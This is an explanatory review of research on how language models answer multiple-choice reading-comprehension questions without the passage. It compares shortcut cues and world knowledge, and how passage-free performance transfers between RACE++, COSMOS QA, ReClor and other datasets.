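# Transfer of answer-option shortcuts between reading-comprehension datasets, and what it shows about dataset bias

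## How can a reading test be answered from its questions and options alone?

Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *"World Knowledge" in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, trained a language model on RACE++, a large collection of English exam questions from China, with every reading passage removed. Without further training, the model correctly answered 54% of the questions in COSMOS QA, a collection of questions about blog stories, also with the passages removed. Random guessing would score 25%.

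Earlier work had shown that a model can score well on a dataset by picking up its quirks, but Liusie and colleagues concluded that this kind of dataset bias could not fully explain their result. A quirk of Chinese exam papers should be of little use on questions that internet workers in other countries were paid to write about blogs. Their paper, published at a workshop in May 2023, also proposes a way for test designers to find questions that candidates could answer without reading the passage. Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which runs language exams, supported part of the research.

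### The multiple-choice item

A multiple-choice reading item consists of a passage, a question about it and several answer options, one of which is right. The wrong options are called distractors because a good one attracts a reader who has misunderstood the passage. Every question in RACE++ and COSMOS QA has four options, so chance, the expected score from guessing at random, is 25%.

A multiple-choice reading test works only if nobody can tell the right option from the distractors without the passage. One RACE++ item shows how easily this fails. Its passage describes what some friends like to wear and mentions that Mina's sister Emma wears a green skirt. The question asks for the name of Mina's sister, and the options are Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. Someone who hasn't read the passage can still rule out David, which is normally a man's name, and so has a one-in-three chance of guessing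 correctly instead of one in four.

A candidate who could rule out two wrong options in every four-option item, then guess between the other two, would score about 50% without knowing any answers. A score of 54% could also come from knowing about 39% of the answers and guessing blindly at the rest, so the average alone does not show whether a candidate ruled out options or knew answers.

People can answer some items without reading the passage. Liusie and colleagues list several on which their model, without the passage, put nearly all its probability on one option. One is "Make-A-Wish is a charity to help", with the options sick children, serious officers, famous actors and popular singers. Another asks what the word "seasick" means. The right option is "to be sick because of the sea", and the distractors include "to be eager to go to the sea" and "that the sea is terrible".

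A shortcut is a rule that picks the right option more often than chance without the reading that the test is meant to require. One example is ruling out a man's name when the question asks for a sister. The usual definition in machine learning is narrower. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. Under that definition, a shortcut that carries over from Chinese exams to blog stories would be almost a contradiction in terms. The wider definition leaves open whether a given shortcut carries over, so experiments can test it.

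### How the models choose

Liusie and colleagues started from ELECTRA-large, a text encoder with 340 million adjustable parameters. An encoder is a neural network that turns text into numbers that later computations can use. ELECTRA's developers had already trained it on a large body of general text. Because of this pretraining, a model can use the fact that David is a man's name when answering an exam question, even if it never learned that fact from exam questions.

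For each item the system builds four texts, one per option. Each text contains the passage, the question and that one option. The encoder, with a small output layer on top, converts each text into a single score, and a function called the softmax turns the four scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(option k) = exp(s_k) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + exp(s_3) + exp(s_4)]

Here s_k is the score of option k. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sue, Emma and Jenny each score 1 and David scores −2. The softmax gives each of the three women's names a probability of about 33% and David less than 2%. The system chooses the option with the highest probability.

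The model learns the task during fine-tuning. Training adjusts the parameters of the whole network, including the encoder, to raise the probability that the model assigns to the right option. Liusie and colleagues trained three copies of each system from different random seeds and reported the accuracy of the three combined.

The encoder processes one option at a time, so the model compares options only through their final scores, in the softmax. It can learn that a certain word tends to occur in right options, or that a certain option fits a certain question, but it cannot directly detect that one option differs from the rest. More recent language models often receive all the options in one prompt, and the choice of arrangement has large effects. On ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, *In Case You Missed It* (2024) reports that the gap in accuracy between the "challenge" and "easy"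 sets shrinks by up to a factor of six when the model is given every option at once.

The experiments on shortcuts keep this architecture and cut down the text that goes into it. For the option "David" in the item about Mina's sister, the three main versions look like this:

| System | Text that the encoder scores |
|---|---|
| Full-input | the passage about clothes, "Mina's sister's name is", "David" |
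| Passage-free | "Mina's sister's name is", "David" |
| Options-only | "David" |

Liusie and colleagues call the full-input system "standard" and the passage-free system "no context". The options-only system cannot rule out David because its input doesn't mention a sister.

Each system is trained and tested on the same reduced input. If a system trained on the full input were tested without the passage, a drop in accuracy would be hard to interpret. The model might lack information it needed, or the input might be unlike anything it was trained on. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes the same ambiguity in research on explaining model decisions, where researchers delete the parts of an input that seem most important and measure how much performance drops. Retraining on the reduced data is the standard remedy there too.

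Retraining also changes what the score measures, because the model adapts to whatever information is left. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) finds that accuracy can stay unexpectedly high as a result. This is a problem for judging explanations but useful for measuring how much a test leaks, because a passage-free system that beats chance shows that the questions and options contain usable cues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a full-input system may not rely on those cues, since it has the passage. The score also does not identify the cues. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such methods, adds that a score near chance does not prove a dataset is clean. Liusie and colleagues trained their reduced-input systems with settings tuned for the full-input ones, so a passage-free system with its own tuning might find somewhat more cues.

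### Three datasets

RACE++ extends RACE, a dataset for which Lai, Xie and colleagues (*RACE*, 2017) gathered 97,687 questions that English teachers in China had written for the exams of pupils aged 12 to 18. Some are full questions and others are sentences with a gap to fill (*EMBRACE*, 2023). Liang, Li and Yin (*A New Multi-choice Reading Comprehension Dataset for Curriculum Learning*, 2019) added college English exams and named the result RACE++. The version that Liusie and colleagues used has about 112,000 questions.

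Huang, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) built *COSMOS QA* to test machines rather than pupils. They paid crowd workers in the United States, Canada and Britain to write questions about short extracts from personal blogs. Most of the 35,588 questions ask about things the extract doesn't state, such as the likely cause of an event or what would have happened otherwise. In one, a blogger needs help to get dressed every morning, and the right option explains this by a physical disability that the extract never states. To guard against shortcuts, Huang and colleagues encouraged the workers to give all the options for a question a similar length and style, and to use words from the extract more in the wrong options than in the right one.

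The third dataset, ReClor (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), is much harder and smaller. It contains 6,138 logical reasoning questions from books and websites, over 90% of them from real papers of the GMAT and the LSAT, the admission tests for American business and law schools. The original questions have five options, and Yu and colleagues deleted one wrong option at random to leave four. A typical question gives a short argument and asks which option exposes its flaw or supplies its missing assumption.

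Different people wrote the three datasets for different purposes, and the passages have little in common, so a rule that works across the datasets is more interesting than a rule that works within one.

### What remains when the passage is gone

The most superficial clues lie in the form of the options: their length, wording and grammar, regardless of what they assert. Yu and colleagues looked for such clues in ReClor by counting, for each word in the training set, how often the options containing it are right. One option in four is right, so a neutral word should score about 25%. "Motive" scored 65%, "thereby" 56% and "consequence" 52%. However, each of these words occurs in only 21 to 25 options, and the list shows only the highest scores from a large vocabulary, so luck probably accounts for part of it. Yu and colleagues also found that right options are a little longer than wrong ones,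 averaging 23.1 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 21.8.

A system that doesn't see the passage can also look for the option that best fits the question. Another item listed by Liusie and colleagues asks what children with low self-control are more likely to do. The options are to become wealthy, to do well at school, to plan their finances better and to "adopt negative behaviors". The last option fits because it matches a bad trait with a bad outcome. The system needs the question as well as the options here, because the same option would be a poor choice if the question asked about high self-control. Some questions give a system less to match with the options. Many in ReClor are stock phrases, such as a request for the statement that most strengthens the argument, and Yu and colleagues suggest that these carry little information.

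A cue can even lie entirely in the combination of two parts of a test item. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The experimenters added a code word to each sentence, choosing the words so that the pair identified the correct label but neither word did so alone. In the extreme version of the dataset, a model given both sentences can find every label from the code words, while a model given only one sentence cannot beat chance. Similarly, in a reading test, a system given only the options may score at chance on items that a system given both the question and the options answers easily.

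The remaining source is world knowledge. A reader who has heard of Make-A-Wish, for example, can say whom it helps without the passage. Liusie and colleagues use the term for knowledge that replaces the passage in this way, and they extend it to nearly everything a system does without the passage. Lai and colleagues also list "world knowledge" as a question type in RACE, but they mean knowledge needed in addition to the passage. In their example, the passage gives a park's opening hours as 8 am to 5 pm, and the solver must use arithmetic to work out how many hours a day it is open.

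These sources overlap in practice. Ruling out David requires both knowing a fact about names and matching it to the word "sister". A system that sees only the options may also use knowledge if a distractor is obviously absurd. The distinction still matters because the sources should differ in how well they transfer to a new test. The fact that Make-A-Wish helps sick children holds in every dataset, whereas a habit of phrasing may be specific to one group of writers.

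### Dataset-specific and shared bias

A dataset-specific bias is a pattern in the answer options that predicts the correct answer in one dataset but not in others. The word "motive" in ReClor is probably an example, since nothing suggests that it marks the right answer to a question about a blog. A model that had learned only such patterns would fall to about 25% accuracy on a new dataset, or lower if the new dataset reversed them.

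A shared bias is a regularity that holds in several datasets, for instance because people who write distractors tend to work in similar ways, even without contact with one another. Option length may be a mild example. In COSMOS QA, although writers were encouraged to keep lengths similar, right answers in the development set average 9.7 tokens and wrong answers 9.1, a gap in the same direction as ReClor's. The two gaps may have different causes. Huang and colleagues inserted the short option "None of the above" into many COSMOS QA items, usually as a wrong answer, and that alone could produce most of the difference there. A model that learned from one of these datasets to prefer longer options might still gain a little on the other without understanding the question or knowing anything about the world.

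## How well do models score on their own dataset when the passage is removed?

Much of the early evidence that models learn such patterns came from natural language inference, a task in which a model labels a hypothesis as implied by a premise, contradicted by it, or neither. For SNLI, a dataset of more than half a million premise-hypothesis pairs, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three hypotheses about it, one for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only words and pairs of words as features. It labeled 67% of the test items correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

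The workers' habits account for much of this. To contradict a caption, they often wrote "nobody" or "no", or said the people in it were sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. To write a hypothesis that the caption neither confirmed nor contradicted, they added a cause or a purpose. They may have picked up some of these habits from the instructions, where the worked example paired a caption about two running dogs with hypotheses about "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues called such patterns annotation artifacts, meaning traces of the way people produced the data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" among the top signs of contradiction in SNLI.

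Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their model beat the most-common-label baseline on six datasets and matched it on the other four. The gains were largest where workers had written the hypotheses.

Gururangan and colleagues also concluded that full-input models rely heavily on artifacts, because the best of the three they tested scored 93% on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 73% on the rest. But the remaining items may simply be harder. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the claim more directly by rewriting premises so that the right label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For five of the six possible changes of label in SNLI, a full-input model gave the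 new label in 76% to 90% of cases. The figure was only 42% when the rewritten premise implied a hypothesis that the original had left open. The model had learned to use the premise most of the time, even though it could often have predicted the labels in its training data without it.

### From inference to reading

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, applied the idea to five reading datasets, though not to RACE. Without changing the models, they paired each question with random text instead of its passage. In the Children's Book Test, the question is a sentence from a story with one word missing, and the model picks the word from ten candidates after reading the 20 sentences before it. When the missing word was a common noun, one model scored 54% from the question alone, compared with 71% with the right passage. For missing verbs and prepositions,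 another model did slightly better without the right passage than with it.

Scores fell much more on two of the datasets when the passage was removed. On news stories from CNN, accuracy fell from 78% to 26%. This dataset replaces all names with anonymous labels, which Kaushik and Lipton suggest stopped the model from using what it had learned about particular people. On SQuAD, where the model has to mark the answer in the passage itself, a score for overlap with the right answer fell from 79 to 4. That drop is partly due to the answer format, because a multiple-choice test lists the right answer among the options even when the passage is missing.

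Kaushik and Lipton asked the creators of new datasets to publish one baseline without the question and another without the passage, so that readers could tell how much reading a test requires.

### BERT on multiple-choice tests

Si, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, applied this approach to five multiple-choice datasets using BERT-large, an encoder with 340 million parameters. They trained the model repeatedly, each time after deleting the passage, the question or both from the training data, or shuffling the words.

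The table gives percent accuracy on four of the tests. RACE-M and RACE-H are the middle-school and high-school parts of RACE. DREAM contains exam questions about dialogues, with three options each. MCScript contains questions about everyday activities, with two options each.

| Training data | RACE-M | RACE-H | DREAM | MCScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75.6 | 64.7 | 62.8 | 87.7 |
| Passage shuffled | 63.2 | 56.6 | 46.8 | 86.5 |
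| Question shuffled | 72.7 | 62.5 | 50.5 | 86.7 |
| Both shuffled | 60.6 | 55.0 | 41.2 | 83.3 |
| Question removed | 57.7 | 57.8 | 62.2 | 84.5 |
| Passage removed | 48.1 | 51.5 | 41.9 | 76.8 |
| Both removed | 41.9 | 45.3 | 41.5 | 72.5 |
| *No training: choose the longest option* | 29.1 | 29.2 | 34.3 | 55.0 |
| *No training: chance* | 25.0 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |

Raw accuracies are hard to compare across datasets because chance differs. The model trained without passages scored 76.8% on MCScript, where guessing gives 50%, and 51.5% on RACE-H. Its margin over chance was 71% of the full-input model's margin on MCScript and 67% on RACE-H, but only 46% on RACE-M and 29% on DREAM.

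The full-input model did worse on the high-school questions than on the middle-school ones, while the model trained without passages did better on them. One possible reason is that the high-school options are longer, averaging six words rather than four, so they have more room for cues to the answer. The high-school part also has more than twice as many training questions.

Option length explains little. Always choosing the longest option scores about 29% on both parts of RACE, four points above chance, while the model trained on options alone scored 17 and 20 points above chance. *EMBRACE* notes that test-writing guides tell authors to keep the options about the same length, and the Chinese teachers seem largely to have done so. Choosing the longest option works better on MCTest, a small dataset of questions about stories by crowd workers, where it scores about 35% with four options. On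 the smaller part of MCTest, which has only 280 training questions, BERT trained on options alone scored 31.8%, a little below the longest-option rule. That difference could easily be chance with 240 test questions, but a model evidently needs a fair number of examples to learn such cues.

Si and colleagues altered only the training data, so the model trained without passages still received a passage with every test question. The passage may have helped the model, for instance if it favoured options that shared words with the passage, or confused it, since it had never seen one in training. The scores are therefore not strictly those of a passage-free system. For RACE, they are probably close, because *EMBRACE* cites a similar figure, 47%, from a separate study by Berzak and colleagues (2020).

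Training BERT on passages in random word order lowered its accuracy by barely a point on MCScript and by eight points on RACE-H, where it still did better than a model trained without passages. Si and colleagues inferred that BERT mostly matched keywords and hardly needed grammar. They also tested a normally trained BERT after adding a scrambled string, made from the question and the wrong options, to the end of each test passage. Accuracy on RACE-M fell from 75.6% to 41.0%, although the string did not change the right answer. Sugawara and Inui (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, report a milder version of the same pattern across ten datasets, where a model kept 78.5% of its original score on average when the words within each sentence were shuffled.

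Keyword matching is also a shortcut, but it needs the passage, so it cannot explain how a model performs with only the question and options. Si and colleagues attributed that performance to artifacts and statistical cues in the datasets, and called for more care in constructing new ones.

### The same questions, a stronger model

Huang and colleagues, who created COSMOS QA, published the kind of baseline that Kaushik and Lipton had asked for. They trained BERT-large on four versions of the input. Three years later, Liusie and colleagues did the same with ELECTRA-large, which has about as many parameters, and reported results on the same development set. The table shows both sets of accuracies, in percent.

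| Input | BERT-large, 2019 | ELECTRA-large, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Passage, question and options | 66.2 | 84.5 |
| Passage and options | 63.5 | 79.0 |
| Question and options | 56.2 | 68.5 |
| Options only | 40.3 | 57.4 |

ELECTRA without the passage scored higher than BERT with it. Relative to chance, the improvement was largest with the options alone, where the margin more than doubled from 15 points to 32. Part of the improvement may come from the training settings and from Liusie and colleagues combining three copies of their model, but the questions and options were the same. BERT's 40.3% in 2019 therefore understated how much the options in COSMOS QA reveal about the answers. A low score without the passage depends on the model as well as the dataset, and a stronger model may find cues that a weaker one missed.

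The improvement varies by dataset. On RACE++, ELECTRA scored 57.3% without the passage, and a later system in *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) reached 59.4%. On SNLI, the word-counting classifier's 67% rose only to 70% when *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* used BERT instead. Many of SNLI's cues are single words such as "nobody", which a simple classifier can count as well as a large one. The much bigger jump on COSMOS QA suggests that its cues are subtler, or that using them takes knowledge that ELECTRA, unlike BERT, gained in pretraining.

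### Why one dataset cannot settle the cause

A model that scores above chance without the passage may have learned the habits of the people who wrote the questions. These habits also help on the test questions, which normally come from the same source as the training questions. The model may also have a more general ability, such as knowing which events are likely or spotting an option that makes no sense. Because both explanations predict a score above chance, results from a single dataset are not enough to tell them apart.

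In COSMOS QA, a step meant to deal with questions that needed no reading added a new cue. Huang and colleagues asked workers whether they could answer the questions without the paragraph. In the 2,369 questions that at least one worker had found answerable without the paragraph or without common sense, they replaced the right option with "None of the above", which became the right answer. So that this option would not always be right, they also put it in place of a wrong option in 70% of the other 33,219 questions. Where it appears, it is right only about 9% of the time. A model that never chose it and guessed among the other options would score about 29% over the whole dataset, but this cue would not help on any test without that option.

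Poliak and colleagues found an example of the more general kind in one of their datasets, which asks whether a participant in an event was sentient. Without seeing the sentence that describes the event, their model correctly accepted that "Mr. Falls" was sentient and rejected the same claim about a campaign. Campaigns are not sentient in the real world either, so this pattern would hold in any dataset. Poliak and colleagues called it a different category of dataset bias, one that is not strictly wrong as language understanding but makes the item less useful as a test of inference. An accuracy figure, however, does not distinguish correct answers based on this kind of world knowledge from those reached by avoiding "None of the above".

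Newer language models can answer questions before any training on the dataset, so researchers can partly separate the effect of patterns in the dataset from that of knowledge the model already had. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for tests about images and videos, with the pictures removed. They scored a language model before and after training it on other questions from the same test. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding in which more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2", training raised the score by 17.9 points, which suggests that the model learned patterns in the test. On MMMU, which requires a lot of factual knowledge, training barely changed the score, yet GPT-4o answered 52% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, which suggests that it used knowledge it already had.

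Neither Si and colleagues nor Liusie and colleagues could make this comparison. Their encoders need a new output layer to score the options, and the scores are meaningless until training has set that layer's parameters. Even with newer models, some of the gain from training may come from a general skill, such as ruling out implausible options, rather than from learning the quirks of one test.

Testing on a second dataset avoids this difficulty, because the quirks of the first should not help there. How much this test proves depends on how much the two groups of writers differ. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained classifiers on hypotheses written by language models. The classifiers did much better on hypotheses from other language models than on those people had written for SNLI, which suggests that the language models' hypotheses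 had similar quirks.

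## How much of this ability carries over from RACE to COSMOS QA and other tests?

Liusie and colleagues trained two systems on each of RACE++, COSMOS QA and ReClor, one with the full input and one without the passage, then tested all six on all three datasets without further training.

### The experiment

The training sets differ greatly in size, and Liusie and colleagues trained their models for more passes through the smaller ones.

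| Dataset | Training questions | Passes | Questions used for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | 100,388 | 2 | 5,642 |
| COSMOS QA | 25,262 | 5 | 2,985 |
| ReClor | 4,638 | 10 | 500 |

Liusie and colleagues chose the number of training passes, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and the number of questions per step by trial on the full-input systems, then reused these settings for the passage-free systems. The right answers to the official test questions of COSMOS QA and ReClor are not public, so the scores on those two datasets come from the development sets, which the researchers had also used to choose the settings. This probably inflates the full-input systems' scores slightly on the datasets they were trained on.

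The next table shows the percentage of correct answers. Each figure is for three copies of the model combined, and chance is 25% everywhere.

| Trained on | Input | RACE++ | COSMOS QA | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | Full | 85.0 | 70.1 | 48.6 |
| RACE++ | Passage-free | 57.3 | 54.0 | 34.8 |
| COSMOS QA | Full | 66.8 | 84.5 | 41.2 |
| COSMOS QA | Passage-free | 38.7 | 68.5 | 27.8 |
| ReClor | Full | 52.7 | 41.7 | 69.8 |
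| ReClor | Passage-free | 31.3 | 33.1 | 51.8 |

The passage-free system trained on RACE++ scored 57.3% on RACE++ and 54.0% on COSMOS QA. This small drop understates how much was lost in the transfer, because the questions and options in COSMOS QA contain more clues to the answer than those in RACE++. A passage-free system trained on COSMOS QA itself scored 68.5% there, 14.5 points higher than the system trained on RACE++.

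### The retained share

The retained share measures a transferred system against one trained on the test dataset itself, with the same inputs. It counts only the part of each score that lies above chance:

retained share = (accuracy of transferred system − chance) / (accuracy of system trained on the test dataset − chance)

For the passage-free system trained on RACE++ and tested on COSMOS QA, this gives (54.04 − 25) / (68.51 − 25) = 29.04 / 43.51, or 67%. A system that only guessed would have a share of zero. The share is negative if what the system learned lowers its accuracy below guessing, and above 100% if the transferred system does better than the one trained on the test dataset.

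| Trained on | Tested on | Retained share, passage-free | Retained share, full-input |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | COSMOS QA | 67% | 76% |
| COSMOS QA | RACE++ | 42% | 70% |
| RACE++ | ReClor | 37% | 53% |
| ReClor | RACE++ | 19% | 46% |
| ReClor | COSMOS QA | 19% | 28% |
| COSMOS QA | ReClor | 10% | 36% |

Some loss is normal when a model moves to a new test, even when it can read the passage, but the full-input systems retained more than the passage-free systems in all six cases. The difference is largest from COSMOS QA to RACE++, where the full-input system kept 70% of the possible margin and the passage-free system kept 42%. Looking up an answer in a passage is probably much the same task in an exam as in a blog, while what a system learns from questions and options alone seems to depend more on their source.

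Yu and colleagues provide some evidence that training on RACE with the full input teaches more than cues in the options. They trained RoBERTa-large, an encoder similar to BERT, on RACE and then on ReClor. It answered 65.1% of ReClor's 1,000 test questions correctly, compared with 55.6% after training on ReClor alone. About 80 of the 95 extra correct answers came from the 560 questions that none of five options-only models had answered correctly in all four of its training runs.

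The retained share depends as much on the comparison system as on the transferred one. The comparison system for ReClor learned from only 4,638 questions, and with more data it would probably score higher, which would lower the shares for ReClor. The comparison system for COSMOS QA had seen thousands of training questions with the inserted option "None of the above", which Huang and colleagues report as the right answer to 8.7% of the development questions. A system trained on RACE++ could not have learned how to treat that option in COSMOS QA, and this may explain part of the third that it failed to retain.

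### Which differences are larger than chance

A test with few questions gives an imprecise score. If a system has a probability p of answering each of n questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a system that guesses, this is 1.9 percentage points on ReClor's 500 questions, 0.8 on COSMOS QA's 2,985 and 0.6 on RACE++'s 5,642.

The 54.0% on COSMOS QA is more than 36 standard errors above chance, so luck cannot explain it. The passage-free system transferred from COSMOS QA to ReClor scored only 27.8%, or 139 correct answers. Guessing would give 125 on average, and about one guesser in twelve would get at least 139, so the system's retained share of 10% could easily be zero.

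The other systems that answered without the passage all clearly beat chance on datasets they weren't trained on. Even the one trained on ReClor's few thousand logic questions did so, by only six and eight points on the other two datasets, but both margins were about ten standard errors.

The shares are also uncertain because both accuracies in the formula contain error. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval is roughly 62% to 72% for transfer from RACE++ to COSMOS QA and about 20% to 53% for transfer from RACE++ to ReClor. The ReClor interval is so wide that the reported 37% is evidence of little more than some carryover.

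### Why the direction matters

Training on RACE++ helped more on COSMOS QA than the reverse, probably because RACE++ is larger. It has four times as many training questions as COSMOS QA and over twenty times as many as ReClor. Models made more passes over the smaller datasets, which reduced this difference but didn't remove it. During training, a model processed about 201,000 questions from RACE++, 126,000 from COSMOS QA and 46,000 from ReClor, counting repeats. A model also learns less from repeats than from new questions, since it can memorise the answers.

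RACE++ is probably more varied too. Its questions come from exams at three levels, from middle school to college, and include items on the meaning of words such as "seasick". Huang and colleagues steered the writers of COSMOS QA towards questions about the causes of events, their effects, facts about people or things, and what would have happened otherwise. A system trained on these questions without the passages gets a lot of practice in judging what is likely in everyday life, but that doesn't help much with a vocabulary question.

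ReClor differs from both in form. Yu and colleagues report that its options average 20.6 tokens, compared with 5.3 in RACE. Its stock questions also give a model little help in choosing an option. Three large models that they trained on the options alone scored 42% to 43% on the test set, and 43% to 46% with the question added. A system trained on ReClor without the passages therefore has little opportunity to learn how an option can fit a question, which it would need for an item like the one about Mina's sister.

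The differences in size, variety and form would all affect the results in the same direction, so the table cannot show how much each contributes. Training on a random quarter of RACE++ would have removed the difference in size, but Liusie and colleagues did not try this.

### What Liusie and colleagues concluded

Liusie and colleagues concluded from the 54% score on COSMOS QA that performance without the passage "cannot be explained purely by dataset bias". They think the systems use a meaningful skill unrelated to comprehension.

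The word "purely" leaves room for dataset bias as part of the explanation, and the retained shares suggest that it is needed. Even in the best case, a third of the margin over chance did not carry over, and in the other five cases more than half was lost. The conclusion is stronger against bias specific to one dataset than against bias the datasets share, because shared bias would also carry over.

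Such results also varied in an earlier experiment on natural language inference. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) trained a simple neural network on only the hypotheses of SNLI or MultiNLI, a similar dataset, and tested it on other datasets, again without the premises. The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random example with a certain label higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

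On SICK, whose sentences were prepared by a different method, the network scored 0.625 after training on SNLI and 0.608 after training on MultiNLI. On JOCI, another inference dataset, it scored close to 0.5 after training on SNLI and below 0.5 after training on MultiNLI. The same kind of cue thus helped the network on SICK but misled it on JOCI. A simple network trained only on hypotheses is unlikely to have learned much about the world, so its success on SICK probably reflects similarities in wording.

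### Dialogues, speeches and a negative control

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, repeated the transfer from RACE++ and added two kinds of spoken material. They again combined three copies of ELECTRA-large and used the same training settings. Because the network scores each option separately, a system trained on questions with four options can also answer questions with two or three. The table shows accuracy in percent.

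| Test | Chance | Full-input | Passage-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | 25.0 | 86.8 | 59.1 |
| COSMOS QA | 25.0 | 73.2 | 52.8 |
| ReClor | 25.0 | 48.8 | 38.0 |
| DREAM | 33.3 | 86.0 | 46.1 |
| IBM-Debater, human transcripts | 50.0 | 65.0 | 50.0 |
| IBM-Debater, automatic transcripts | 50.0 | 62.0 | 50.0 |

The first three rows show how much results vary between training runs. On COSMOS QA, the new passage-free system scored 52.8% instead of 54.0%, which lowers the retained share only from 67% to 64%, so that finding is stable. On ReClor, it scored 38.0% instead of 34.8%. That is a difference of 16 questions, but it raises the share from 37% to 49%, so no exact figure for ReClor is stable.

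On DREAM, a dataset of questions about dialogues, the passage-free system beat chance by almost 13 points. That is a larger margin than BERT achieved when Si and colleagues trained it on DREAM itself without the dialogues (41.9% accuracy). ELECTRA is a stronger model than BERT, so comparing the two results doesn't properly measure how much of the ability carries over, but the results show that a system can exploit shortcuts in DREAM without training on it. DREAM is a less demanding test of transfer than COSMOS QA because its questions, like those in RACE++, come from English exams for Chinese learners, and the question writers may well have had similar training and habits.

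IBM-Debater contains 200 recorded speeches on 50 controversial topics, with the speeches on each topic balanced between the two sides. The system must decide whether the speaker is for or against. A passage-free system gets the topic and the two possible answers but no speech. If the wording is the same for every speech on a topic, the system must give the same answer each time, and exactly half of those answers will be right, whether or not it picks the more popular or more reasonable side.

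This makes IBM-Debater a negative control, a test on which a sound method should find nothing. A score of 60% for the passage-free system would have meant a flaw in the experiment, such as a trace of the right answer in the input. The system scored exactly 50%, which removes that worry for this dataset. The result does not show that speeches are less prone to shortcuts than written texts, because the balance comes from how the speeches were chosen, and written texts could be balanced the same way.

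The full-input system did better than chance on IBM-Debater, even though the speeches average about 1,000 tokens and Raina and colleagues had to cut them off after 512. Most of the useful information came early. The system scored 64.5% with only the first fifth of each human transcript, almost as much as with all the text it could take in, and 52.5% with only the last fifth.

### Professionally written exams

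Teachers wrote RACE's questions without a large testing organisation to try them out first. Before using a question in a live exam, Cambridge University Press & Assessment tries it out on native speakers and selected learners, and holds it back if it performs badly. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* applied systems trained on RACE++ to 448 of these pretested questions, which span four levels of a European scale of language ability, from B1 (intermediate) to C2 (the highest).

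| Level | Questions | Full-input | Passage-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 115 | 90.4 | 50.4 |
| B2 | 222 | 73.4 | 48.6 |
| C1 | 72 | 56.9 | 51.4 |
| C2 | 39 | 64.1 | 48.7 |

Altogether, the passage-free system answered 222 of the 448 questions correctly, or 50%. Trying out questions on candidates evidently did not remove the cues. One reason may be that candidates in these trials have the passage, so a question can perform well even if it is easy to guess without it. The system did score somewhat lower on Cambridge's questions than on those of RACE++, where it got 59.4%. It is unclear how much of that difference comes from better questions and how much from the move to a new test, because the comparison does not include a passage-free system trained on Cambridge questions.

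Passage-free accuracy hardly changes between levels, while full-input accuracy falls from 90% at B1 to 57% at C1. The Cambridge analysis takes this as evidence that harder exams are harder because they demand more comprehension. That interpretation is plausible, but the upper levels have so few questions that the standard error of the passage-free score is about 6 points at C1 and 8 at C2, enough to hide a moderate rise or fall. At C1, a system trained on RACE++ answered only four more of the 72 questions correctly with the passage than without it.

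### Long articles and short news paragraphs

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) tested transfer from RACE to *QuALITY*, a very different dataset of questions about articles and stories that average about 5,000 tokens. Most of the 22 freelancers who wrote the questions had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Pang and colleagues also minimized the overlap between the writers of the training and test questions, so that a model would gain little from learning one writer's style.

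Pang and colleagues tested five models with the questions and options but no article. They trained some only on QuALITY's 2,523 training questions, some only on RACE's 88,000, and some on RACE first and then QuALITY. They do not say outright whether they also removed the passages from RACE during training. If they did not, the models trained only on RACE were not strictly passage-free, and the missing article at test time may have lowered their accuracy. The table shows accuracy on QuALITY's 2,128 test questions, in percent, with chance at 25%.

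| Model | QuALITY only | RACE only | RACE, then QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 36.6 | 33.8 | 38.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 26.4 | 36.6 | 40.4 |
| DeBERTaV3-base | 38.2 | 34.7 | 41.4 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 39.7 | 36.5 | 43.3 |
| T5-base | 30.1 | 36.5 | 36.4 |

All five models beat chance by 9 to 12 points after training on RACE alone. The retained share is between 73% and 78% for RoBERTa-base and the two DeBERTa models, similar to the passage-free result for COSMOS QA. It is 225% for T5-base and over 800% for RoBERTa-large, because these two models learned little or nothing from QuALITY's small training set and the formula therefore divides by a number close to zero. A high retained share can thus result from a poor comparison system as well as from strong transfer.

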